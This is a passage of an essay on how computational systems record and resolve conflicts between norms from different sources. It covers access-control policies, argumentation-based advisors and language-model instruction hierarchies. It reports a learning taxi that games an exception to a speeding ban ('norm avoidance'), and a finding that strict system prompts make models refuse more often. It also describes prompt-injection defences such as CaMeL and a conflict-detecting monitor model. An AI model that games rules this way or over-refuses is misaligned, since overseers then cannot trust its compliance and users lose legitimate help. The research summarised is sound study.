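Lawyers traditionally give priority to the higher authority, the more specific norm and the later norm, using rules developed for authorities within one hierarchy. A program can apply all three rules to tagged records, but they give different results in case *a*, the Dutch doctor who has met the criteria. The authority rule gives no answer, because the Dutch parliament and the Vatican have no common superior. The specificity rule favours the doctor, since N1 concerns doctors who meet six criteria and N2 concerns everyone, but the date rule goes against him, since N3 is later than the Dutch act.

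Even within a hierarchy, a norm that loses to a higher-ranked one often remains valid. When a national statute conflicts with EU law, national courts must refuse to apply the statute, but the European Court of Justice held in 1998 that the conflict doesn't make it cease to exist. The statute can still govern cases that EU law doesn't reach. A store can do the same by adding a note, "overridden in this case by X", and leaving the overridden norm's record unchanged.

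Access-control software has priority rules too. XACML, another OASIS standard, is a language for writing policies on who may use what. Each policy that applies to a request returns "permit" or "deny", and a "combining algorithm" turns the results into one decision. ODRL, a W3C language for the terms on which people may use digital content, has a simpler "conflict" setting. Suppose an encoder writes N1 as a policy that permits the release of the drug in case *a*, and N2 and N3 as policies that deny it.

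| Setting | Outcome at the drug cabinet |
|---|---|
| XACML, deny-overrides | refusal |
| XACML, permit-overrides | release |
| XACML, first-applicable | release if N1 comes first in the list, otherwise refusal |
| XACML, only-one-applicable | an error, because several policies apply |
| ODRL, "prohibit" | refusal |
| ODRL, "perm" | release |
| ODRL, "invalid" (the default) | no valid policy |

Deny-overrides is a sensible choice for confidential files, because wrongly refusing access usually does less harm than wrongly granting it. It's much less obvious which mistake is worse at the drug cabinet, where a wrongful refusal leaves a patient in unbearable suffering and a wrongful release kills someone. An administrator who picks a setting from this list is deciding, perhaps without noticing, whether the Dutch parliament's rule or the Vatican's prevails when they conflict.

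By default, XACML returns only "permit" or "deny", the plainest form of collapse. Version 3.0 can optionally also return a list of every policy that applied, including those whose effect differed from the decision. With this option on, the hospital's log would show that N2 and N3 applied but were overridden. In ODRL, each rule can include an "assigner", the party that issued it, so the sources are recorded before any conflict. If rules then conflict, the "invalid" setting discards the whole policy, including any rules nobody disputed, so it treats the sources equally only by following none of them.

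### Ranking roles

In *Solving Normative Conflicts by Merging Roles* (1995), Laurence Cholvy and Frédéric Cuppens attach norms to roles. A person with several roles takes on the norms of each, and an order of preference over the roles settles any conflict. Cholvy and Cuppens later applied the same idea to conflicting regulations. The approach also applies to a Catholic doctor at hospital H, which orders its doctors to carry out every request that meets the Dutch criteria. He must refuse if his role as a Catholic ranks above his role as an employee, and comply if it ranks below.

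In the logic that Cholvy developed for merging databases, each conclusion carries the order that produced it. Adapted to the doctor, the two results look like this:

$$[C > H]\; O(\neg a) \qquad\qquad [H > C]\; O(a)$$

Both formulas can be true because each covers only what follows from a particular ranking. This improves on a bare verdict, since a reader can see that the answer depends on putting the Church first. The formula doesn't show who chose the ranking, so the store needs another tag for that.

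A designer also has to decide how much of a lower-ranked source to keep when it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Cholvy distinguishes a "trusting" merge, which drops only the conflicting items, from a "suspicious" merge, which drops the whole lower-ranked source. If the Church ranks above the hospital, a trusting merge removes the hospital's order to carry out requests but keeps its rule that doctors must report every death and its rule about washing hands. A suspicious merge removes all three. Suspicious merging makes sense for witnesses, because someone who is wrong about one fact may be wrong about others, but it makes little sense for employers, because staff who refuse an immoral order still have to wash their hands.

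### The smart home

A fixed order of sources is crude, since few people would want the law, or their employer, to always prevail. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes setting the arguments from each source against each other first. The program, named after the cricket who is Pinocchio's conscience, acts as an adviser inside a machine. In the paper's example, a house with cameras and air sensors detects marijuana in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. The house can alert the adults, alert both the adults and the police, or do nothing.

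The family, the manufacturer and the law supply eight norms, each with the values it serves.

| Norm | Source | Content | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | family | a child who smokes marijuana is behaving badly | health |
| F2 | family | alert the parents to bad behaviour | responsibility |
| F3 | family | once the parents know, don't alert the police | autonomy |
| M1 | manufacturer | do good to consumers | good to consumers |
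| M2 | manufacturer | obey the law | legality |
| M3 | manufacturer | don't report consumers to the police unless the law requires it | privacy |
| L1 | law | a minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally | health, legality |
| L2 | law | alert the police to illegal behaviour | legality |

The program builds arguments from these norms. The parents' argument leads from F1, F2 and F3 to the conclusion that the house should not call the police. The manufacturer's argument leads to the same conclusion from M1 and M3, while the legal argument leads to the opposite conclusion from L1 and L2. The child adds that L1 doesn't apply to medical use, but a sensor reading indicates that this use is recreational.

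To sort these out, the program uses an argumentation framework, a structure that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It consists of arguments and a record of which attacks which. A set of arguments is acceptable if no member attacks another and the set counterattacks everything that attacks it. Here the sensor reading defeats the child's argument, and nothing attacks the sensor reading. The parents' and manufacturer's arguments each conflict with the legal one. That leaves two acceptable sets that can't grow any further:

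- the legal argument and the sensor reading, so the house calls the police
- the parents' argument, the manufacturer's argument and the sensor reading, so it doesn't

After removing one bad argument, the framework has no way to choose between the two remaining sets. Liao and colleagues therefore assume a ranking of values, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health. They then try two ways of comparing sets. Under the "democratic" principle, a set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. When all the values are ranked in a single order, this amounts to comparing each set's highest value. Legality ranks highest, so the set containing it wins and the house calls the police. The "elitist" principle, as they define it, amounts to comparing each set's lowest value. Both sets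 include health, the lowest value in the ranking, so they tie.

If responsibility ranks above legality instead, the democratic principle selects the parents' side and the house does not involve the police. The eight norms and the attacks between arguments are unchanged, so the ranking decided the case, and no stakeholder supplied it. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to provide such rankings when they approve a product, and suggest that users could set their own where little harm is possible. They list the origin of the ranking as an open problem. They also worry that a stakeholder who writes its norms after seeing everyone else's may have an unfair advantage.

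The tags work fairly well here. Each argument carries the names of its contributors and the values it promotes, so the house can explain that it called the police because of L1 and L2, and which arguments it rejected. But the example misrepresents the manufacturer's position. M3 makes an exception for reports that the law requires, and L2 requires this one, so the manufacturer has no obvious objection to a call to the police. The parents' objection can't change what the law requires. If the encoder respected the exception in M3, only the parents would oppose the call.

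### Three methods in the Jiminy advisor

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) uses three methods instead of only ranking values, and ranking comes last. Each stakeholder has its own normative system, and each argument is labelled with the stakeholders whose norms it uses. The stakeholders share a vocabulary, the observed facts and a list of which statements are incompatible.

The main example is a smart speaker that records its users and picks up signs of a danger to many lives. Its manufacturer is registered in Norway.

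| Source | Norm |
|---|---|
| law | the manufacturer's device should comply with the law |
| law | a company doing business in Norway should comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation |
| household | a device that collects data should protect its users' privacy |
| household | a device that finds a grave threat should report it |
| manufacturer | a device that finds a grave threat should collect data without permission |
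| manufacturer | registration in Norway counts as doing business there |

The program first considers each stakeholder separately. The household's duties of privacy and reporting conflict, and in the encoding privacy defeats reporting. This leaves the law requiring legal compliance, the household requiring privacy and the manufacturer requiring data collection. Each pair of these requirements conflicts under the list of incompatible statements.

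The first method puts everyone's arguments into one framework, so that they can attack each other. The second also pools the norms, so that one argument can combine norms from different stakeholders. The manufacturer accepts that registration counts as doing business in Norway, and the law requires such businesses to comply with the GDPR. Combining these norms gives a new argument, labelled with both names, that the device should comply with the GDPR. The program uses the third method, a set of rules that rank the stakeholders according to the situation, only if a conflict remains. In the example, the law outranks the manufacturer when a device collects data. The law also outranks the household when there is a grave threat, but otherwise the household ranks higher.

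| Stage | Acceptable sets of duties |
|---|---|
| each stakeholder alone | comply with the law / protect privacy / collect data |
| arguments pooled | collect data and report the threat / protect privacy |
| norms pooled | comply with the law and the GDPR and report / collect data and report / comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
| stakeholders ranked | comply with the law and the GDPR and report |

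Pooling the norms makes the problem worse by turning two options into three. Liao and colleagues give a variant in which the law permits the device not to protect privacy, and the second method does settle that case. In the main example, though, a ranking decides the outcome, as it did in the smart home.

This ranking is better documented than the one in 2019. Its rules form a separate normative system that belongs to the advisor, and the program can cite them. If a user asks why the speaker didn't protect her privacy, the program can identify the household's argument, the legal argument that defeated it, and the rule that put the law above the household because of the threat. The final answer also keeps one of the household's own norms, the duty to report. A stakeholder can't gain priority through its own disputed description of the situation. But Liao and colleagues take the ranking rules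 as given, so the label "advisor" still doesn't identify who wrote them.

Some design choices affect the outcome before anyone applies a ranking. The list of incompatible statements has no source tag, and it treats complying with the law as incompatible with protecting privacy, which is strange when the law in question includes the GDPR. Some incompatibilities also apply in only one direction, so collecting data without permission counts against complying with the law, but not the reverse. As a result, when the program pools the arguments, neither acceptable set includes the duty to comply with the law.

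Permissions are a larger problem. In the advisor, a permission always defeats a conflicting obligation, whoever issued them, because Liao and colleagues treat permissions as exceptions. This is reasonable when a legislature makes an exception to its own rule. It also fits a point they take from Eugenio Bulygin, that a lower authority can't prohibit something once a higher one has permitted it. But neither reason explains why a permission from the Dutch parliament should defeat a prohibition from the Vatican, which isn't a lower authority.

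N1 permits a doctor to end the life of a patient who can no longer decide but left a written declaration, while N2 forbids it. At the first stage, the advisor looks only for incompatible obligations. N1 doesn't oblige the doctor to act, so the advisor finds no dilemma and recommends that the doctor refrain. If it goes on to pool the arguments, N1's permission defeats N2's prohibition, and the advisor no longer recommends refraining. The Vatican therefore prevails if the program stops early, and Dutch law prevails if it continues. Liao and colleagues leave the stopping point to the designer. They suggest stopping at the earliest stage without a dilemma in sensitive applications, and working through the stages until time runs out in urgent ones, such as driving.

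The labels can also distort the ranking step. Under the current definition, an argument outranks another if its label contains every name on the other's label and at least one more. The GDPR argument, labelled with the law and the manufacturer, therefore outranks the manufacturer's own argument for collecting data, even if the ranking puts the manufacturer above the law. This is probably an oversight, but it would give an advantage to any stakeholder who could work somebody else's norm into its argument.

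Sometimes even the ranking leaves a dilemma. The advisor can then let the machine choose freely, or pass on the duties from a largest collection of acceptable sets that don't conflict. Liao and colleagues say they can't give a general answer. They support the whole design with proofs and worked examples, but no test on a real device.

### A taxi that learns the norms

The Jiminy advisor approves actions before the machine performs them, so it can't learn from how they turn out. A doctoral thesis from Luxembourg tries to fix this. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, joins the advisor to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. (His supervisor, Leendert van der Torre, is one of the advisor's designers.)

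The advisor now acts as a judge. After each action, models of the stakeholders, which Alcaraz calls avatars, argue about whether each norm applies in the new situation. For example, a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar objects that taxis may stop for passengers, and the police avatar replies that this exception doesn't hold when there is a parking space nearby. If the norm still applies after the argument and the taxi has broken it, the judge records a violation. If two stakeholders' arguments attack each other, a fixed ranking of stakeholders decides between them. If the ranking can't decide, the norm doesn't count and the judge records no violation of it.

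The taxi learns to estimate the expected reward and expected violations for each action. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one of those with the highest expected reward. The estimates below are for an illustration in which a customer is waiting near a parking space in a city.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| stop at once | 100 | 1 |
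| drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on at 50. Alcaraz rejects the simpler method of deducting violations from the reward, because a large enough reward would then outweigh any violation.

Most of the tags disappear in training. In the basic version, the judge adds up the violations, so the taxi learns that an action counts as one violation but not whose norm it breaks. Designers can instead send a separate signal for each norm, which would let them rank the norms. After training, they can also remove the avatars from the taxi, which Alcaraz recommends for privacy, since a manufacturer may not want its reasoning made public. After an accident, investigators could reconnect the avatars to work out which norms applied, whether the taxi broke one, and whose arguments bore on it. This wouldn't fully explain why the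 taxi acted as it did, because the taxi acted on learned numbers.

Alcaraz tested the design on a ten-by-ten grid with two stakeholders and three norms: no driving on the pavement, no speeding and no stopping on the road. Training took 2,000,000 steps, or about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. In one version, the trained taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points. It lost two because it couldn't tell when morning was about to end and the taxi service to start. In another version, it earned the full 140.5 points without any violations. To imitate a human operator's intervention, a third version sometimes enforced the speed limit even where an exception applied, and the taxi adapted. In a fourth, Alcaraz compared the strict taxi with one that could tolerate a violation, and the tolerant one cut across the pavement for a higher reward.

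The version with the perfect score exploits an exception to the ban on speeding. In the evening, a taxi with a passenger counts as running late, which suspends the ban. Waiting without a passenger carries no penalty in this version, so the taxi waits for evening and then speeds. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and devotes a later chapter to it. The company presumably wrote the exception for taxis that were late by accident, but a log of violations would not record this behavior.

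The experiments also don't test what happens when stakeholders are deadlocked, as hospital H and the Vatican are. In all three of the grid's norms, the objections and replies run in one direction, so there is always an answer and the program never has to use the order of stakeholders. The results show that a program can learn norms with exceptions from two sources in a very small world.

### Probabilities in place of sources

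Another approach starts from the doctor's own uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord ask what someone should do when she doesn't know which moral theory is true. They propose to treat it much like uncertainty about facts. She assigns each theory a probability, works out how choiceworthy each option is according to each theory, and picks the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

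$$EC(A) = \sum_i C(T_i)\, CW_i(A)$$

Here $C(T_i)$ is her degree of belief in theory $T_i$, and $CW_i(A)$ is the value of option A if that theory is true.

Suppose a doctor is 80% confident in a theory on which granting the request is 1 unit better than refusing it, and 20% confident in a theory, based on Catholic teaching, on which granting it is 10 units worse. Granting it has an expected value of $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1.2$ relative to refusing, so she should refuse. If granting it is only 3 units worse on the second theory, the expected value is $+0.2$ and she should grant it. Neither theory provides a common unit that she could use to determine whether 3 or 10 is right.

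MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest rescaling theories that share no unit so that each has the same spread of values over the options. With only two options, the more probable theory then wins, and the doctor goes ahead. A theory on which the act is *infinitely* wrong is harder to handle, because even a one-in-a-million chance that it is true would outweigh everything else. Alcaraz raises a similar worry in the opposite direction, about rewards that can outweigh any violation.

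Giving each source in the store a weight doesn't produce the probabilities this method needs, because disagreement between sources isn't uncertainty about the truth. The Vatican and many of its opponents are each certain of their positions. If a doctor gives the Vatican's position a probability of 20%, that figure describes her own uncertainty and should be attributed to her, since another doctor consulting the same records could have a different figure.

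N1 doesn't belong in the calculation as a rival theory. The method assumes that at most one theory is true, but N1 and N2 are both accurate reports, and the doctor can be completely certain of both. The law still matters to her decision, either as a fact about her situation, since she could go to prison for breaking it, or as an institution she may have a duty to respect.

Sometimes people should also accommodate a view they think is false. The part of N3 that protects doctors from compulsion doesn't depend on how likely an objecting doctor is to be right. A hospital board could be certain that he is wrong and still have good reason not to force him. If the board weighted objections by their probability of being true, the objectors it found least convincing would lose their protection.

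Disagreement can still be evidence. A doctor who learns that thoughtful people have long rejected her view might reasonably become less sure of it. Source tags help her check whether those people reached their conclusions independently. She still has to judge how far to lower her confidence, because counting records can't determine that.

### Whether every method collapses the sources

All these methods end in one action or none, so a critic can say that tagging only delays the point at which several sources are reduced to one decision. Yaacov's complaint that pluralist programs apply one perspective per decision fits nearly all of them. For example, recording that the Vatican disagreed with giving a patient an injection doesn't change whether the patient gets it.

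I think the critic is right that the program must act on one norm, but wrong that its record must collapse as a result. Collapse, as defined at the start, is the loss of sources, and the program can keep the norms it doesn't act on. If it stores them with a note of what defeated them, people can later use them in ways that a verdict alone wouldn't allow.

The smart speaker provides an example of an appeal. It reported a threat because the law outranks the household when there is one. Suppose the household shows that the "threat" was dialogue from a film. With "no threat" entered as a fact, the duties to report and to collect data no longer apply, and the ranking puts the household above the law. The advisor now recommends protecting privacy and complying with the GDPR. The household could aim its appeal at the right fact because the explanation cited the ranking rule and its condition. (The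 new answer also rejects the duty to comply with the law while keeping the duty to comply with the GDPR. That absurdity should lead someone to correct the list of incompatible statements, which is another use for the record.)

The record also helps when the norms change. If the Dutch parliament repealed the 2002 act, a hospital with tagged norms could mark N1 as repealed and run the program again, while one that had stored only "permitted" would have to work out its rules afresh. Over many cases, a log can show how often each source loses. If the family has lost to the manufacturer in all of the last five hundred conflicts, their ranking is worth reviewing, even if each decision seemed reasonable on its own.

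This reply has limits. An appeal can't help a patient who has already died, or one who died in pain after a refusal. Records are no use if nobody reads them, or if their readers can't change the ranking. People whose source is overruled every time may not care much that the program carefully records it. How much tagging achieves therefore depends on whether the action is reversible and whether somebody has the power to revise the priority rule.

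### Handing the decision to a person

A program can also leave the conflict unresolved. XACML's only-one-applicable algorithm does this in a primitive way when it returns an error. A better program would report the conflict, name the sources and refer the decision to a person. This keeps all the tags, and the person can consider things that nobody encoded, such as how the patient seemed that morning.

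But the program has to ask someone specific, and that choice can decide the outcome. Suppose the smart home reports its dilemma to the parents. That alerts them, as F2 requires, and under F3 the police should then stay out of it, so the matter is settled in the family's favour before anyone has answered. If the house asks the police instead, it has already done what L2 requires. Even the manufacturer's helpline wouldn't be neutral, since M3 is about keeping consumers' affairs private.

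The program also has to do something while it waits. A drug cabinet that refers a decision to the hospital's ethics board stays locked until the board replies, so the patient meanwhile gets the result that N2 requires. When a decision can't be reversed, a second opinion is often worth a day's delay. Waiting is a poor default if the board meets once a month and the patient has a week to live. A car with a pedestrian ahead can't wait at all, so its designers have to settle the priority rule in advance and publicly take responsibility for it.

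## Source tags in language models

In the systems described so far, people encode the norms and a program applies fixed rules to them. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can do either job. A model can read the Dutch act and write out N1, or it can answer the doctor directly without using the store. In both cases the model may omit or misstate a source, because the way it generates text doesn't force it to keep the tag.

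### Turning a standard into rules

Using a model to turn a statute directly into solver code combines several decisions in one step, such as what the text means, which exceptions it has and how to name things in the code. A lawyer who finds a wrong answer has trouble locating the mistake. *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and Ji, 2026) separates these decisions with an intermediate format called MONIR. It sits between technical standards and answer set programming, which Li also used to find conflicts between institutions. A person or a language model drafts the MONIR records, someone reviews them, and the solver does the reasoning.

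MONIR has factual rules (left) and normative rules (right):

$$n : \kappa \leadsto \ell \qquad\qquad n : \alpha \Rightarrow \omega$$

Here $n$ is the rule's name. A factual rule adds evidence for or against $\ell$, depending on whether its condition $\kappa$ holds. A normative rule outputs $\omega$ when its condition $\alpha$ holds, unless another rule exempts the case. The output $\omega$ can be an obligation, a prohibition, a permission, a recommendation for or against something, or an exemption from another rule. The program stores evidence for a fact separately from evidence against it, so a fact can have both, as in Belnap's four-valued logic.

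The running case is easy to enter, with $F$ for a prohibition:

$$n_1 : \text{criteria} \wedge \text{reported} \Rightarrow P(a) \qquad\qquad n_2 : \top \Rightarrow F(a)$$

The symbol $\top$ means that $n_2$ has no conditions. Suppose a doctor has met the criteria, ended the patient's life and reported it. Under the default reporting policy, the program detects a violation of $n_2$ and a "hard" conflict between $n_1$ and $n_2$, and returns two verdicts, "noncompliant" and "conflicted". This is better than "forbidden" alone, since a reader can see the conflict and look up both rules. The result still favours the Vatican's rule, because a permission in MONIR can't cancel a violation. Only an exemption can stop a prohibition from applying, and the Dutch parliament can't grant exemptions from Catholic teaching.

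MONIR has no field for a rule's issuer or its bearer. That is reasonable for a single technical standard, where every rule has the same issuer. A designer who wanted to store N1 to N4 could keep a separate table linking $n_1$ to the Dutch legislature and $n_2$ to the Vatican. Every permission or prohibition the program produces carries its rule's name, so the table would identify the rule's issuer.

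The table wouldn't help with definitions, which an encoder would have to enter as factual rules. An example is the case of a patient who can no longer decide, when the store contains both the Catechism's definition of euthanasia and the WMA's.

1. The Catechism's definition adds evidence that the injection is euthanasia.
2. The WMA's definition adds evidence that it isn't, because the patient lacks capacity.
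3. The condition of the WMA's rule against euthanasia now has evidence on both sides. The program marks the rule "contested" but still issues the prohibition.

This is the same mistake as with the untagged glossary, except that the "contested" mark shows the reader that something is wrong. But stored evidence doesn't include the name of the rule that added it, so a dispute about the meaning of a word looks much like a dispute about the facts, such as two conflicting reports on the patient's condition. An encoder could avoid this with separate terms, such as "euthanasia as the WMA defines it".

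Yang and colleagues prove that the program always reaches one definite result from given evidence, in polynomial time. When evidence is missing, deciding whether some way of filling the gaps would make the doctor noncompliant is NP-complete, so the time required may grow exponentially with the number of gaps. They report no experiments, and their proofs take the records as given, so they leave open how accurately a language model would write those records.

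Other researchers have measured parts of the task. In 2022 Abhilasha Sancheti and colleagues published a collection of contracts in which annotators had marked the deontic modality separately for each party, because a clause about rent, for example, is an obligation for the tenant and an entitlement for the landlord. In 2023 Samyar Janatian and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn articles of legislation into decision paths for a legal expert system. In a blind comparison, 60% of its paths were at least as good as those written by people. Current models are much stronger, so this figure is mainly of historical interest. In 2025 Elias Horner and colleagues used models to encode parts of an Australian consumer code for telecommunications companies in defeasible deontic logic, and concluded that well-guided models can come close to what experts write.

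The documents in each of these tests came from a known source, so the models never had to identify who issued a rule. A news article that quotes a bishop, a minister and a doctors' federation would be a harder test, and more relevant to a store that mixes sources.

The target format may also affect accuracy. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) compares four formal languages, including answer set programming and first-order logic, on three sets of reasoning problems, and finds that the choice of language affects the results. The problems are logic exercises, not statutes, so the results don't show whether a model would do better with MONIR or with LegalRuleML. The encoder tag should give the model's name and version whichever format the model uses.

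### Authority levels

Chatbots already use a crude kind of source tag. Each part of the text that reaches a model has a label for its sender. The developer (a company that builds a product on the model) writes standing instructions, the user types messages, and tools such as search engines return results.

OpenAI ranks these senders in its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave. It published the current version on 29 October 2026 and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Every policy in the Spec and every instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. For example, OpenAI's safety rule overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be mocked for fun overrides OpenAI's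 lower-level policy against abuse.

The table lists the levels from highest to lowest. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the October text with its predecessor and calls the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

| Level | Issuer | What it gives way to |
|---|---|---|
| root | OpenAI | nothing |
| system | OpenAI | root rules, and OpenAI's own system messages |
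| developer | developers | the levels above |
| user | users, and OpenAI for some defaults | the levels above; users can also explicitly set aside OpenAI's defaults |
| guideline | OpenAI | any instruction, even an implied one |
| no authority | tool results, quoted text | everything (the model should treat it as information) |

A level combines a source tag with a priority rule. The label "developer" identifies the sender, and the order of the labels determines whose instructions prevail. OpenAI can change either without changing the other. In October it moved its principle on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) also reports. OpenAI is still the source of the principle, but the user can now override it.

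A rule's level alone is a poor record of its source, because OpenAI's own rules appear at several levels and the user level holds both what users ask for and what OpenAI assumes they want. Within a level, other rules determine priority. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, explicit instructions took priority over implicit ones, and then later instructions over earlier ones, much like the legal rule that the later norm prevails.

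The bigger difference from a tagged norm is that a level records who delivered an instruction, not where it originated. Suppose hospital H builds an assistant on one of OpenAI's models and puts its order about euthanasia requests in the developer message. A Catholic doctor then pastes paragraph 2277 of the Catechism into the chat. As quoted text, the paragraph has no authority. If he adds "follow this", it has a user's authority, and if a Catholic hospital pasted it into its own developer message, it would have a developer's. The Vatican is the source in all three cases, but the paragraph's rank depends on who gives it as an instruction.

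Dutch law has no sender in the conversation, so it has no level of its own. It can matter because OpenAI's rules refer to it. Mowshowitz notes that the new text puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" in describing the root level's purpose. This works like the bridge rule by which a hospital adopts the WMA's policy.

Anthropic takes a looser approach in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. The constitution names three kinds of principals, or parties whose instructions Claude should take into account: Anthropic, operators (who roughly correspond to OpenAI's developers) and users. Claude should usually trust them in that order, but Anthropic says this isn't a strict hierarchy. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn Claude against their basic interests. For instance, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with,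 even if it can't say why. An operator that gives clearly harmful instructions also loses some trust. Claude should treat instructions inside a shared document or a search result as information, not as commands.

A ranking that depends on the situation, like the one in the Jiminy advisor, is harder to state and test than a fixed order, but it may give better results. Under a fixed order, hospital H could have its assistant hide from a doctor that the WMA opposes forcing him to take part, if no root or system rule prevented it. Under Anthropic's approach, Claude would at least have to consider whether hiding this works against the doctor's interests.

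### How well models follow the levels

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes following an instruction from following an instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instruction prevails when two conflict. A model can be good at the first and bad at the second, so a useful test has to measure both.

IHEval, which Zhihan Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, tests models with 3,538 examples across nine tasks. The examples cover system messages, user messages, earlier conversation and tool results. Instructions from these different levels agree in some examples and conflict in others. Every model did much worse when they conflicted, and the best open-source model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. But *IH-Benchmark* points out that IHEval writes the tool calls and results in advance, so it doesn't test a model that chooses its own tools and changes things as it goes, as a drug cabinet's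 controller would.

*Control Illusion* (2025), by Yilin Geng and colleagues, tests models on conflicting instructions that a program can score. For example, the system message might require an answer in capitals and the user message one in lower case. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed the system message less than half the time on average, although they could mostly follow the same instructions when there was no conflict. They also followed some formatting instructions more readily than the opposite instructions, whether these came from the system message or the user.

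Geng and colleagues later attributed the two instructions to people who differed in authority or expertise, or to a majority and a minority. These labels influenced the models more than the official distinction between system and user did. This is a problem for tagged norms because it suggests that a source tag can act as an unwritten priority rule. A model that reads "the Vatican forbids this" and "a local politician proposes to allow it" may give the Vatican more weight simply because of how people write about popes and politicians. A designer could check for this by swapping the names on the two norms and seeing whether the answer changes.

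These results come from 2024 models, and training has helped since. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers described IH-Challenge, a set of training tasks built around conflicts between levels. Training GPT-5-Mini on it raised the model's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of those tests include deliberate attempts to break the hierarchy, so the scores aren't comparable with IHEval's 48%. Still, the levels clearly affect the responses of a model that gets 94% of such cases right.

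The remaining failures may depend on things that should be irrelevant, such as the language of an instruction. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) presents XIH-Bench, which has 78,894 test items in six languages. Items in the reference condition contain a task and one instruction. The conflict condition adds a contradictory instruction from a lower level, so the drop in performance between the two isolates the effect of the conflict. The items cover conflicts between system and user, system and tool, and user and tool instructions, and they vary the language of each instruction while keeping the task the same. As the title indicates, compliance depends on language. If hospital H writes its rules in Dutch and a doctor types in English, a model might rank their instructions differently than if both used Dutch, even though every label is correct.

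These benchmarks also don't check whether a model mentions the instruction it overrode, which matters for a tagged store. They measure only whether the higher-ranked instruction prevailed. If hospital H's developer message says to discuss only hospital policy, and a doctor asks what the Catechism teaches, a model could obey perfectly and still answer as if the Catechism had no position. Obedience to the ranking therefore doesn't rule out collapse. A better test would also ask the model which instructions conflicted, who sent them and why one prevailed.

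### Tags in words and tags in code

A designer can write the priority rule in plain words and hope that the model follows it. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes several versions of such a rule. One is a vague instruction to respect the instruction hierarchy. Another gives the order explicitly, with system first, then developer, then user. A third adds that if the model can't resolve a conflict from the information it has, it should ask for clarification or state the limitation. The paper's general finding is that system prompts affect a model's overall tendency to refuse or comply more than its ability to distinguish requests it should refuse from those it shouldn't. A hospital that added a strict priority rule might therefore get an assistant that refuses more often, even when nothing conflicts.

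*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) adds a checking step. A model acting as a monitor is prompted only to look for conflicts between the latest message and earlier instructions of higher rank, not to answer the user. If it finds one, it names the conflicting instruction and the order that applies, such as "system > user", and drafts a warning for the model that will answer. This output is useful to a tagged store as a short record of what conflicted and which level should prevail. But the monitor can miss a conflict, and the answering model may not follow the warning, which is only more text in its input.

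Other methods keep the label outside the text. Instructional segment embeddings, which *IH-Benchmark* lists among the methods for improving compliance, give each piece of text a numerical marker for its level. Users can't type this marker, and the model can't confuse it with ordinary words. But the model has to learn what the marker means during training, so it can still give a lower-ranked instruction too much weight.

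A tag becomes binding only when a separate program checks it. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built such a check into CaMeL, a system they published in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model processes emails, web pages and other outside material but can't use any tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks that record against fixed policies before every action. In a revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test suite, compared with 84% for a system without this protection.

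A policy for a hospital drug cabinet could be "release the drug only on an order from the hospital's prescription system". If a relative writes in an email that the hospital has approved the request, that claim is still tagged "email" and the cabinet stays locked, however convincing a model finds the wording. This resembles non-interference, since untrusted text can't change which actions the program allows.

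The interpreter tracks values as they pass between the models and the tools, but not inside a model. If the second model reads the Catechism and the WMA's declaration and writes one paragraph about both, the interpreter can only label the whole paragraph with both sources. The label doesn't show which sentence came from which source, or whether the model made one up. A program that needs the two positions separately should have the model summarise each document in its own call, though each summary may still contain mistakes. Somebody also has to write the policies, so the hospital still has to decide whose rule prevails at the cabinet.

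### Source labels in training data

Most of what a model can report about euthanasia comes from its training text, not from anything in the conversation. Developers usually train models on documents without saying where each one came from. A model then learns, in effect, a mixture over all the sources $m$ that might have produced a text $x$:

$$p(x) = \sum_m p(m)\, p(x \mid m)$$

A source $m$ with more text in the training data has a larger $p(m)$, whatever its authority. Adding the source to the start of each document lets the model directly learn $p(x \mid m)$, the probability of text $x$ given its source. This is at least a step towards keeping the Vatican's statements separate from the Dutch government's.

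Tianyu Gao and colleagues tested source tags in 2025 in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put a web address such as en.wikipedia.org in front of each document. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out so that the finished model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinary one on a range of tasks with 33% less data. Users could also steer the model by putting an address in front of a prompt. For example, adding wikipedia.org led to fewer harmful answers.

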